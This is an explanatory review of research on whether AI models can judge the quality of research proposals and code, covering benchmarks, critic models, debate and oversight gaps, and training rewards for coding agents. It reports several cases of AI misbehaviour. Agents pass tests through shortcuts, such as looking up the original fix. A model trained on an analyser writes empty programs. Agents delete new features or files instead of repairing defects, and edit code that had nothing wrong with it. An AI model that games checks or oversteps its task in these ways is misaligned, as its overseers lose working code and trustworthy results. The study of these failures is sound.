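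Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Two proposals could enter the benchmark as a pair if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated human performance at 77%, which is how often the scores of researchers who hadn't been in the same discussion supported the first researcher's choice.

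Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, but this is weak evidence of any ability. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, and the top score among 19 independent guessers would average almost 60%. The best argument against pure luck is that Fable 5 improved when it reasoned for longer, from 48% to 60% when comparing proposals and from 46% to 58% when scoring them one at a time.

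Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its total was 60%, so it must have got only about a quarter right on the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. A research manager would most often want help with this second kind of choice. The rubric told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but according to Baig and colleagues, the models' explanations suggested that the question drove 42% of their choices on these pairs. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' results on the 18 pairs by 17 points.

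The order of the two proposals also affected models' judgments. When the proposals were swapped, a model's stated probability that one was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of being first, but the models whose answers changed most with the order still tended to do worse.

The models released after Fable 5 scored no higher. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so it could miss a modest improvement, but its results give no sign that general progress in AI has made models better at this kind of judgement.

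Coding ability may be a poor guide to judgement more generally. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a separate benchmark in which models choose between two ways of continuing a long task. GPT-5.5 came second of 11 models on this benchmark but eighth on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding. DeepSeek V4 Flash came tenth on the first and fifth on the second. With so few models, the correlation between the two rankings could be anywhere from almost zero to very strong.

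### What TASTE implies for research

On this evidence, a model should not decide alone which safety research to pursue. But TASTE measures agreement with researchers. Nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which were worth doing, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right.

Before discussion and filtering, the researchers themselves agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The 77% applies to pairs that one confident researcher thought were far apart in quality. When two proposals are similar in quality, there may be no expert consensus for a model to learn or match.

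A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. A model that could look up earlier work or try a small experiment might do better.

A model doesn't need to judge an idea well in advance if an experiment can quickly show that the idea was bad, but no experiment can quickly show whether a question deserves a year of work.

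### CriticGPT and debate

Even when a model's verdict is unreliable, its critique may help a person reach a better one. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, so the researchers had known flaws to test the critic against. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer false ones.

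In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and a less capable judge picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. It works only if a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

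Reviewing code may be harder for AI models than judging debates. In 2025, Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one in several games. With a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players would be expected to win about ten games out of eleven, the overseer succeeded in 51.7% of debates but only 10% of attempts to spot a backdoor in code.

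Tests from 2026 suggest that another round of criticism helps somewhat. Pereira and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own reviews, and every model found more of the known bugs. GPT-5.2, which did best at the first attempt, gained only 2.9 to 5.7 points, depending on the judge, and the gain could have been due to chance. In CRBugBench, adding a second agent to improve GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews raised the share of bugs in the top five by about two points and doubled the cost.

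Discussion between people doesn't automatically help either, because two people can come to agree with each other without getting closer to what anyone else thinks. In TASTE, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53% before it and 49% after, across all levels of confidence. Agreement rose only for those who ended up strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and that comparison is small enough that the rise could be chance.

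### When a critique is easier to check than the work

A maintainer has to be satisfied that the `distinct()` patch in Django works on every supported database and with every kind of column before approving it. If a critic points out that the query fails on PostgreSQL when the model has a column of geometric points, the maintainer can check that in a few minutes, even without having thought of it, because one failing example proves the flaw.

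The same applies to some research. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra treated runs with no answer as a finding. A critic needed only to point out how many runs were empty, and anyone could then check the logs. But if a critic says that a function belongs in another component, or that a research question isn't important, the person checking needs nearly as much knowledge as the critic to tell a correct objection from a persuasive mistake.

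A critic's silence is also much harder to interpret. Suppose 30 of 100 passing patches have a hidden flaw, and a critic finds 21 of them without raising any false alarms. The critic reports no flaws in the other 79 patches, but 9 of them (11%) are still flawed, and the maintainer has no critique to help locate those flaws.

Using several critics helps only if they miss different bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol left the known bug out of its top five findings on about 43% of tasks. If three reviews missed bugs independently at that rate, all three would miss the bug on only about 8% of tasks (0.43³). Yang and colleagues had another agent combine three such reviews, and the combined review still missed the bug on 39% of tasks. Combining reviews from three different models did no better, missing it on 40%. The combining agent may have discarded some correct findings, but much of the gap probably comes from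 bugs that are hard for all these models to find.

Critics can also miss the same flaw because they read the same misleading text. In one pull request for Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the description both said what a condition was meant to do, but the condition did something else. Every model approved it. When reviewing a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as an example of correct code and checked the rest of the file against it.

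Debate has the same weakness, since neither model can raise an objection it doesn't know about. Models may also favour work like their own. In Epoch's tests, Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Training a model to satisfy a judge can make matters worse by rewarding flaws the judge overlooks. A second critic is most likely to help if it has information the first lacked, such as the neighbouring Django ticket about point columns or the result of running the query on PostgreSQL.

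## Improving hidden quality without retraining the model

A team using a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the prompt, have the model revise its work, or generate several versions and pick one. Most of these techniques improve on a single attempt, but they look much less impressive compared with simply using the same number of model calls for fresh attempts and keeping the best.

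### How the techniques work

| Technique | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Quality instruction | Add a request for readable, efficient or secure code to the prompt. |
| Planning first | Have the model outline the program's structure, then write the code. |
| Analyser loop | Run linters and security scanners, return a few warnings to the model, and keep its revision only if it passes the visible tests and has fewer warnings. Repeat. |
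| Self-revision | Have the model criticise its own code and then rewrite it. |
| Reviewer agent | Have a second agent, which didn't write the code, criticise it before the rewrite. |
| Best-of-n | Generate n versions separately, discard those that fail the visible tests, and keep the one that a ranking signal scores highest. |

The cheapest option is to ask for quality in the prompt. Orlanski and colleagues tested this in SlopCodeBench, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The prompts cut initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code still deteriorated at the same rate as it did without them. The prompts also raised the cost of each step by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

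A model told to improve correct code may break it. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, in which first attempts solved 95.1%. A second call to revise the answers fixed 4 programs but broke 51, lowering the score to 66.5%. Adding a confidence check before the second call preserved the original score, but only because it skipped the revision on 163 of the problems.

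A different model may make a better reviewer, depending on which model writes and which reviews. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 recent competition problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a draft, and the other read it and wrote the final program without running any code. Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's review lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts from 91.4% to 82.8%, breaking 13 correct programs and fixing 3.

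### Why equal budgets change the conclusions

Adding Claude as a reviewer raised GPT-5.5's score by 18 points, but Claude alone solved slightly more tasks than the pair and cost $0.23 per task instead of $0.44.

The same problem arises when a technique that makes several calls is compared with a single attempt. Suppose half of a model's attempts pass the visible tests, and 60% of those are acceptable. A single attempt is then acceptable 30% of the time. If a team makes n independent attempts and picks one of the passing ones at random, the chance of ending up with acceptable code is:

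P(chosen code is acceptable) = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) × P(acceptable | passes)

Here p is the share of attempts that pass. With four attempts, the result is 94% × 60%, or about 56%. A revision technique that uses four calls and produces acceptable code 45% of the time beats a single attempt by 15 points but does worse than four fresh attempts.

The formula also shows that the team can't get above 60% by sampling more attempts, because the visible tests don't separate acceptable code from code with hidden flaws. To do better, the team needs a ranking signal that detects some of those flaws.

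*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares such techniques with repeated sampling on small models, giving each the same number of generated tokens. None was significantly better than sampling, and the six that were significantly worse all have the model judge or rewrite its own output. The intervals are wide enough that some techniques could still have modest benefits.

### Ten techniques on four models

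Kadam's October 2026 review, which includes the SusVibes re-test, applies this comparison to maintainability, efficiency and security as well as correctness. Kadam ran ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two Gemma 4 models, with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls, but tested the three that involve retraining only on the Gemma models. For techniques that need one call, such as a quality instruction, Kadam used the remaining calls for best-of-n.

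The results for Gemma 4 31B with up to four calls are typical:

| Technique | Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | AI judge's score (1 to 5) | Working and secure on BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (one call) | 26.5 | 3.74 | 33.0% |
| Quality instruction | 24.7 | 4.03 | 36.1% |
| Planning first | 23.6 | 4.03 | 35.0% |
| Analyser loop | 10.2 | 3.94 | 38.4% |
| Self-revision | 24.6 | 4.21 | 35.0% |
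| Reviewer agent | 23.1 | 4.16 | 35.5% |
| Retrieved style guides and examples | 20.1 | 4.16 | 39.2% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 40.1% |

Every technique beats the single attempt in every column. Compared with best-of-four, only the analyser loop is ahead, and only on warnings.

Kadam's best-of-n uses analyser warnings to rank candidates, so the fairest comparison is on measures that play no part in the ranking. On code complexity, the judge's score and two security benchmarks, best-of-four matched or beat each of the other techniques that need no retraining in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons. Many of these were ties within the margin of error. Two human raters scored a sample of the code, and their ratings showed no clear difference between best-of-four and any other technique.

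The apparent gains came from using best-of-n to choose among several attempts. With a single call, the quality instruction increased warnings on all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines. The prompts for these maintainability tasks already stated a quality requirement, so this shows only that another general request adds little. Asking for quality can still work, since a one-sentence security reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Wu and colleagues' tasks.

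Kadam gave each method the same maximum number of calls, but the analyser loop, self-revision and the reviewer agent often stopped early and used about 60% of them on average. That gives best-of-n some advantage. Kadam also didn't match the number of tokens, and calls vary in length.

Most of these tasks are short, so the results may not carry over to agents working on whole projects. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks in real repositories, Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of tasks in a single attempt, 76.6% with a reviewer agent and 71.9% with best-of-four, differences that are within the margin of error. With the analyser loop it did clearly worse, solving 66.2%.

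### Comparing 66 published techniques

Kadam's review covers 628 studies from July 2021 to October 2026. Of these, 84% measured correctness, but only 70 (11%) measured any quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. A technique for making code more secure might therefore make it harder to read without the study detecting it.

Kadam ran 66 published techniques on the same model, Gemma 4 31B, favouring those with the most citations or the largest reported gains. Each used its published settings, with at most 16 calls per task. Kadam compared each technique with best-of-n on the main measure of the quality it targets. CodeChain did better by more than the 95% margin of error, 22 techniques did worse by more than that margin, and the other 43 were within it.

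The single win over best-of-n is about what chance would produce. If all 66 techniques were exactly as good as best-of-n, each would have a 2.5% chance of appearing better beyond the 95% interval, so we would expect one or two wins (66 × 0.025 = 1.65). Chance can't explain the 22 losses. However, 51 of the 66 techniques scored higher than a single attempt on every measure of their target, so a study that used a single attempt as its baseline could easily have reported a success.

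The 43 ties could hide useful gains, because the margin of error on the main security measure was typically about six points. The main comparison used best-of-n with about four calls, while some techniques used more and others fewer. But Kadam also compared each family of techniques with best-of-n at closer to that family's usual number of calls, and the overall results barely changed. Fourteen techniques had no published result that Kadam could use to check the reimplementation.

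Kadam is the review's only author and relied heavily on AI to produce it. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts, read most of the full texts and extracted the data. Kadam then reviewed its decisions, and a second engineer at the same company independently recoded a sample. The engineer agreed with the model on 91.4% of the title-and-abstract decisions, but on only 79.1% of the judgements about whether a result had improved or worsened. Kadam left out 687 of the 1,777 reports sought because their full text wasn't available. The counts from the literature are therefore approximate. The experiments don't depend directly on these counts, though the extracted data influenced which 66 techniques Kadam tested.

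### When only the measured number improves

The analyser loop gives the model a list of warnings to remove. On all four models, the loop's code had about half as many maintainability warnings as the code chosen by best-of-four, but the AI judge scored it 0.17 to 0.54 points lower. A second judge, from another company, also preferred best-of-four on three of the four models.

The warning count greatly exaggerates the improvement, but that doesn't mean the loop made the code worse. The first judge preferred the loop's code to a single attempt for three of the four models. A team whose customers require a clean analyser report may still want the loop, but it should measure readability some other way.

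Kadam found the same pattern among the 66 techniques. Of the 29 aimed at security, 23 produced code that triggered fewer security-scanner warnings than best-of-n's did, but only 6 produced code that was both working and secure more often. All 22 efficiency techniques made programs run faster on one benchmark, but only 9 improved on a measure based on processor instruction count, which varies much less from run to run.

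In an earlier experiment that Kadam cites, human reviewers rejected 55% of the AI revisions that had passed analysis by CodeQL. Another study found that effectively empty output earned a perfect score on a standard maintainability index because it contained nothing to penalise.

### Choosing a patch with an agent-written rubric

Best-of-n needs a good ranking signal, but a general analyser has no rules specific to the task. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) instead had an agent write a rubric for each task.

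The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the issue, explores the repository, and writes about 20 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The criteria cover where the patch makes changes, whether it meets the issue's requirements, whether it avoids shortcuts such as weakening tests, and how the code should behave when it runs. GPT-5 reads each candidate patch without running any code and marks each criterion as met or not met. The patch's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

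Raghavendra and colleagues used these scores to choose among 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests:

| Method of choosing | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| AI-written tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| AI judge that reads only the issue and patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
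| Agentic rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The benchmark's own tests (upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beats the next best method by 3.5 to 4 points, partly because Claude explores the repository to write it. When Claude wrote the rubrics from the issue alone, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points. Writing a rubric and grading 16 patches cost about $0.29 per task, compared with $0.52 for the AI-written tests. Neither figure includes generating the patches.

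These gains show that rubrics help to pick patches that pass tests, but not that the chosen patches have fewer hidden flaws. Rubric-based criticisms of patches that pass the tests but score below 0.7 are more relevant evidence for that. In a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 classified 54% of these criticisms as useful and 46% as poor. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so a check by maintainers would be more convincing.

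In one case, saving a chart in the plotting library Matplotlib caused a crash if the chart contained a smaller inset chart. A patch stopped the crash by treating the inset as having no size. It passed the tests, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when working out the saved image's margins. One criterion in the rubric was that the inset keep its correct position and size.

The same rubric required the patch to set a particular variable in a particular method, although a developer could fix the crash in other ways. Raghavendra and colleagues describe this as one of the main kinds of poor criteria. Others penalize harmless interface changes or style choices, repeat another criterion, or contradict the issue or the human fix. Even the human fixes met only about 82% of the weighted criteria on average, often losing points for changing a different part of the code than the rubric specified.

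Poor criteria do less damage when a team is choosing among patches, because a criterion that every patch fails doesn't affect the ranking. They matter more if the team rejects every patch below a fixed score, or trains a model on the scores.

### Repairing a violation or deleting the code

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested whether agents asked to fix a rule violation rewrite the offending code or simply remove it. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests that each added a small feature to an open-source project. In one pull request, a data-handling module imported code from the web interface, which the project's design forbids. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times, first reviewing the changes without help, then using findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that reports where a violation is and what a repair should achieve.

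The largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, got rid of the defects in 80% of its unaided runs. But in 44 of the 125 runs (35%), it did so by removing the new feature, usually by deleting the file. It repaired the code and kept the feature in only 45% of them.

CodeAssure also warns the agent if it has deleted a file that the pull request added. Wynter ran the experiment with and without that warning:

| Model | Unaided | Findings without the deletion warning | Findings with the deletion warning |
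|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% repaired, 10% removed | 54% repaired, 15% removed | 69% repaired, 6% removed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% repaired, 25% removed | 70% repaired, 23% removed | 90% repaired, 2% removed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% repaired, 35% removed | 85% repaired, 14% removed | 93% repaired, 0% removed |

A repair counts only if the code also compiles and keeps the feature. Telling the agents exactly what was wrong produced many more repairs, but Sonnet removed the feature almost as often as before, and Haiku did so more often. Removals became rare only when the checker also flagged deleted files. Even then, agents could satisfy a rule by deleting code inside a file. Across all conditions, 21 apparent repairs to Python projects removed a data check that the pull request had added but left the file in place, so the deletion warning didn't apply.

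The large gains from CodeAssure's findings are probably close to a best case. Wynter is affiliated with the company that develops the checker, which already had each project's rules, including the types that Wynter broke. It found all 31 defects, whereas nine free analysers without those rules found 8 between them. A review by GitHub Copilot in its default configuration didn't significantly raise the repair rate. Agents using CodeAssure could also have a second session, while unaided agents had only one. Wynter didn't test whether using the checker to choose among several unaided attempts would work as well at the same cost.

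Unaided agents also changed code that had no defects. On five such pull requests, Sonnet edited the code in all 25 runs, and Fable edited it in 20 and removed the feature in the other 5. When CodeAssure reported no problems, agents using it left the code alone, but they had been told only to fix the reported findings. The unaided agents had been told to review the change and fix any problems.

An agent that relies on a checker's findings can overlook what the checker misses. In one pull request, a change to a function had broken four calls to it, but CodeAssure reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker, it had fixed the problem every time.

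## Training rewards for qualities that tests miss

Choosing the best of several patches doesn't change the model that wrote them, so it will have the same habits on the next task. A developer who can retrain the model can also use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or judge scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding agents, the score usually comes from tests, so the model learns nothing from differences the tests don't detect.

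### Why test rewards treat good and poor patches alike

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares a group of attempts at the same task, as SecureVibe's training does. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

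Suppose a model makes four attempts at Django's duplicate-menu bug. One uses `Exists()`, one uses `distinct()`, one copies a block of existing code into a second file, and one crashes. If the first three pass the tests, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean (0.75) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.433) gives each passing attempt an advantage of +0.577 and the failure −1.732. Training therefore reinforces all three passing approaches equally. It also favours whichever passing approach the model already uses most often. If two of the three passing attempts had used `distinct()`, that approach would have received twice as much reinforcement in total.

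If all four attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. This happens more often as models improve. With 16 attempts per task, a model with an 80% pass rate passes all 16 on about 3% of tasks, while a model with a 99% pass rate does so on about 85%.

### Adding an analyser's verdict to the reward

The simplest remedy is to add a quality score to the test score. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, used this weighted sum:

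reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

Quality is 1 if a static analyser finds no flaw in the code and 0 otherwise. Code that doesn't run gets −1. The researchers trained small models with this reward and with each half of it alone. On 85 database tasks, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Reward used in training | Passed the tests | No flaw detected | Both |
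|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Weighted sum | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on tests alone made the model better at the task, but the programs it wrote were almost always insecure, because nothing in the reward discouraged it from pasting a visitor's text straight into a database query. In early experiments, training on the analyser alone led a model to write empty programs, which contain no flaws.

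A weighted sum can still reward code that doesn't work. If the two halves count equally, a clean program that fails every test earns 0.5, the same as a working program with a security hole. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a way to avoid this by awarding the extra points only to code that passes the tests. SecureVibe does something similar by giving code that doesn't work a negative reward, whether or not it is secure.

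Yao and colleagues used the same analyser to train the models and to grade them, so the 100% shows only that the model learned to satisfy that analyser. Such gains may not extend much beyond what the analyser measures. Kadam fine-tuned two models in three ways, and the fine-tuned models clearly beat best-of-n only on the number of analyser warnings. Only 15 of the 124 training studies in Kadam's review checked for side effects on other qualities.

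### Selecting training examples with a rubric

A reward model, which is trained to score outputs, could in principle learn to detect when a patch ignores a project's conventions, which an analyser cannot do. But *Themis* (2026), which tests reward models on pairs of programs, finds that most existing ones that output a single number do little better than chance on maintainability and security. The largest model trained for *Themis* did much better, although its accuracy ranged from 59% to 100% across datasets.

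A generative reward model is an AI judge whose verdicts serve as a training signal. When it grades against a rubric, the total is usually a weighted sum of its scores on the individual criteria.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, used such a judge to collect better examples for a coding agent to imitate. In one version, the agent proposes three or five possible actions at each step. The judge sees the issue, the work so far, the proposed actions and the project's real fix. It scores each action on four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning from earlier findings, and avoiding errors. The agent takes the highest-scoring action. The finished attempt becomes a training example only if its patch passes the tests.

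The original model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on 500 examples chosen by tests alone raised this to 36.6%, and training on examples the judge selected raised it to between 39.3% and 42.6%. The judge's selection also reduced the share of tasks on which the agent made an avoidable error, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, from 32.7% with tests alone to between 27.4% and 31.3%.

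These are gains in pass rate and efficiency. None of the four criteria directly concerns the quality of the finished code, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure it. An agent that makes fewer mistakes along the way could still produce the `distinct()` patch.

### Scoring each attempt in SWE-TRACE

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes the rubric score in the reward. For each issue, one model writes a rubric that covers which files or functions the agent should change, what kind of edit the issue needs, and how many steps are reasonable. Another model reads the full record of an attempt and gives the attempt a score, s, between 0 and 1. The scoring model learned from pairs of attempts in which an AI judge had picked the better one.

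Han and colleagues call the scoring model a process reward model, a term that usually means a model that scores every step. During training, though, it scores each attempt only once, at the end. It scores individual steps later, when the trained agent works on a new issue and must choose between possible actions.

The reward combines s with the test result:

- If the patch fails: reward = (1 − γ) × s
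- If the patch passes: reward = γ + (1 − γ) × s

The constant γ lies between 0.5 and 1, which guarantees that every passing patch earns more than every failing one. With γ set to 0.8 for illustration, four attempts might work out like this:

| Attempt | Tests | Rubric score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 0.9 | 0.98 | +0.80 |
| B | Pass | 0.5 | 0.90 | +0.57 |
| C | Pass | 0.1 | 0.82 | +0.34 |
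| D | Fail | 0.5 | 0.10 | −1.71 |

The cleanest passing attempt now gets more than twice as much reinforcement as the poorest. If D also passed, the advantages would be +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, so the model would still learn something, and training would discourage C almost as strongly as it discourages a failure.

The judge's accuracy is very important because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. If all four attempts pass, rubric scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. A difference that is little more than noise in the judge's scoring can therefore affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

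Han and colleagues compared this reward with one based only on tests, starting from the same models. The share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved rose from 36.2% to 38.9% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 61.1% to 63.5% for one with 30 billion, a gain of about a dozen issues each. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens. Scoring individual steps while the agent worked helped the larger model more, raising its result to 71.2%.

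Han and colleagues are right that test rewards can't distinguish better patches from worse ones among those that pass. But they measured only issues solved and resources used, such as tokens and running time, so it is unknown whether the patches improved. Their rubrics could penalise good work, because they specify where the agent should make its changes. Raghavendra and colleagues, who used rubrics only to choose among finished patches, found that such criteria sometimes count against a valid fix made elsewhere in the code.

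### Gagar ranks the patches that pass

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes the most direct attempt to reward qualities that tests miss. Its system, Gagar, compares all the attempts at a task side by side. The grader is an agent that can read the repository, the patches, the test results and the full record of each attempt, and can run further checks. Seeing several solutions together makes it easier to notice that one contains fifty unnecessary lines.

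The grader gives each passing patch from 1 to 5 points on five criteria:

score = 0.30 × approach + 0.25 × precision + 0.20 × minimality + 0.15 × lack of side effects + 0.10 × consistency with the codebase

It then sorts the patches into three tiers, ranks them within each tier, and converts each rank into a factor. The best patch in the top tier has a factor of 1, and a patch with major defects has a factor of 0.2.

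Gagar subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, each passing patch therefore starts with an advantage of +0.25 and the failure with −0.75. Gagar then moves credit between the passing patches:

new advantage = old advantage × factor / average factor of the passing patches

| Patch | Factor | Advantage from tests alone | Advantage with Gagar |
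|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.37 |
| Middling | 0.85 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Major defects | 0.20 | +0.25 | +0.07 |
| Fails the tests | – | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The passing patches share a total of 0.75 in both columns. Dong and colleagues also tried reducing the credit for poor patches without transferring the difference to better ones, which left the penalties for failure larger than the rewards for success. Over 30 training steps, the agent's average attempt grew from about 47,000 tokens to 114,000, and its results became unstable.

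Under Gagar, even a passing patch with major defects keeps a small positive advantage, so a mistake by its grader does less damage than a mistake by SWE-TRACE's judge can. But Gagar discards every group in which all the attempts pass, so it can't teach the model to write cleaner solutions to tasks it always solves, except through habits the model picks up on harder tasks.

After 28 training steps, the model trained with Gagar solved 62.2% of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 50.2% for the model trained on tests alone. Part of this gap came from a decline in the tests-only model, which had solved 58.5% at step 20. Dong and colleagues stopped its training at step 28 because of the decline. Gagar's best result was 63.4%, at step 44, so its advantage over a tests-only run stopped at step 20 would be about five percentage points.

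Dong and colleagues measured quality separately by having Claude Opus 5, which wasn't the grader used in training, review patches for 30 DeepSWE tasks without knowing which model had written them. The Gagar model's patches that passed the tests had an average win rate of 69.8%. Its average quality score, which also counts patches that failed, was 4.03, compared with 3.70 for the tests-only model.

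This is better evidence than a pass rate that training can improve qualities the tests miss, but it is limited. Claude Opus 5 applied the same five criteria as the reward, and the comparison took place at step 28, when the tests-only model was already deteriorating. A blind review of both models' passing patches by maintainers, as in METR's study, would show whether they also prefer Gagar's.

### The Qwen team's experiments

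In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published *The Verification Horizon*, a broader study of rewards for coding agents. It proposes that a good reward should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable reward is practical to compute for a whole training run, a faithful one reflects what the user wants, and a robust one stays accurate when a model is training to maximise it. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but capture only part of what users want. AI judges can capture more, but models can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them.

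The Qwen team tried four sources of reward, starting with tests. An agent first removed training tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match their tests, which improved results on two of three SWE-bench variants. Another problem was that models found ways to pass without solving the issue, such as looking up the original fix online. The researchers added a monitor that reviews an agent's commands and penalises such shortcuts. The results below are averages across the three benchmarks:

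| Share of tasks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly 8 points while the share of legitimate solutions rose by 20. Anyone who looked only at test results would have chosen the worse model. But the monitor was also used to count legitimate solutions, so that count includes any shortcuts it missed. The monitor checks how an agent arrived at a patch, which reveals little about the patch's quality.

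For web pages, the Qwen team used an interactive judge. One model plans clicks and keystrokes, a browser carries them out, and another model grades the page's code and recordings of the page against a rubric. Fine-tuning a model on the best of four pages for each task raised its score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. The team did not compare this with fine-tuning on randomly chosen pages, so the extra training alone may account for part of the gain.

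A simpler judge that saw only screenshots and code ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with them on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Rankings average over hundreds of pages, so they can be accurate even when many individual judgments are wrong. Reinforcement learning depends much more on the individual comparisons, because each one affects which attempts the model learns from.

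An autonomous evaluator scored the largest tasks, in which an agent writes an entire project from a description. The evaluator turns the description into a checklist, runs the code, writes its own tests, and gives an overall score. Claude Opus 4.7, used as the evaluator, picked the project with the best test results out of up to four 70.4% of the time. More detailed instructions improved a Qwen evaluator up to a point, but beyond that, more rules made it worse.

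The Qwen team then used an evaluator to choose training examples. The untrained model scored 11.4 on a benchmark of these large tasks. Training on 9,139 randomly chosen examples raised its score to 21.6, and training on the same number chosen by the evaluator raised it to 23.5. Using all 19,050 examples without the evaluator gave 24.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on any examples, rather than from the evaluator's selection. The evaluator was also validated against unit tests, which can't show whether it detects anything the tests miss.

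### What users' reactions reveal

The fourth source was the reactions of users, who know best what they wanted. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant in their daily work. Few of the engineers gave explicit ratings, so a language model classified each reply as positive, neutral or negative. For example, "No, revert it" is negative, while accepting the work and moving straight to a new request can count as positive. Of the replies after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

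The training method, Span-KTO, considers how much more likely each response has become since training began:

r = log P(response | new model) − log P(response | original model)

Training raises r for responses that users approved of and lowers it for those they rejected. The model learns to imitate responses that drew a neutral reply. Compared with imitating every response, this method raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on a private company benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. On tasks the model failed to solve, an AI judge found that the model wasted less effort and communicated better. Imitating all but the rejected responses produced a worse model than imitating every response, probably because much of the work in the rejected ones was still sound.

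These benchmarks mostly measure whether the agent completes the task, so again the gains are mainly in pass rate. Users' reactions could in principle cover much more, since an engineer who reads the diff may object to a copied function or an unnecessary change that no test would catch. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) points out that people without engineering experience find it hard to compare or rate software, so their reactions are less useful here.

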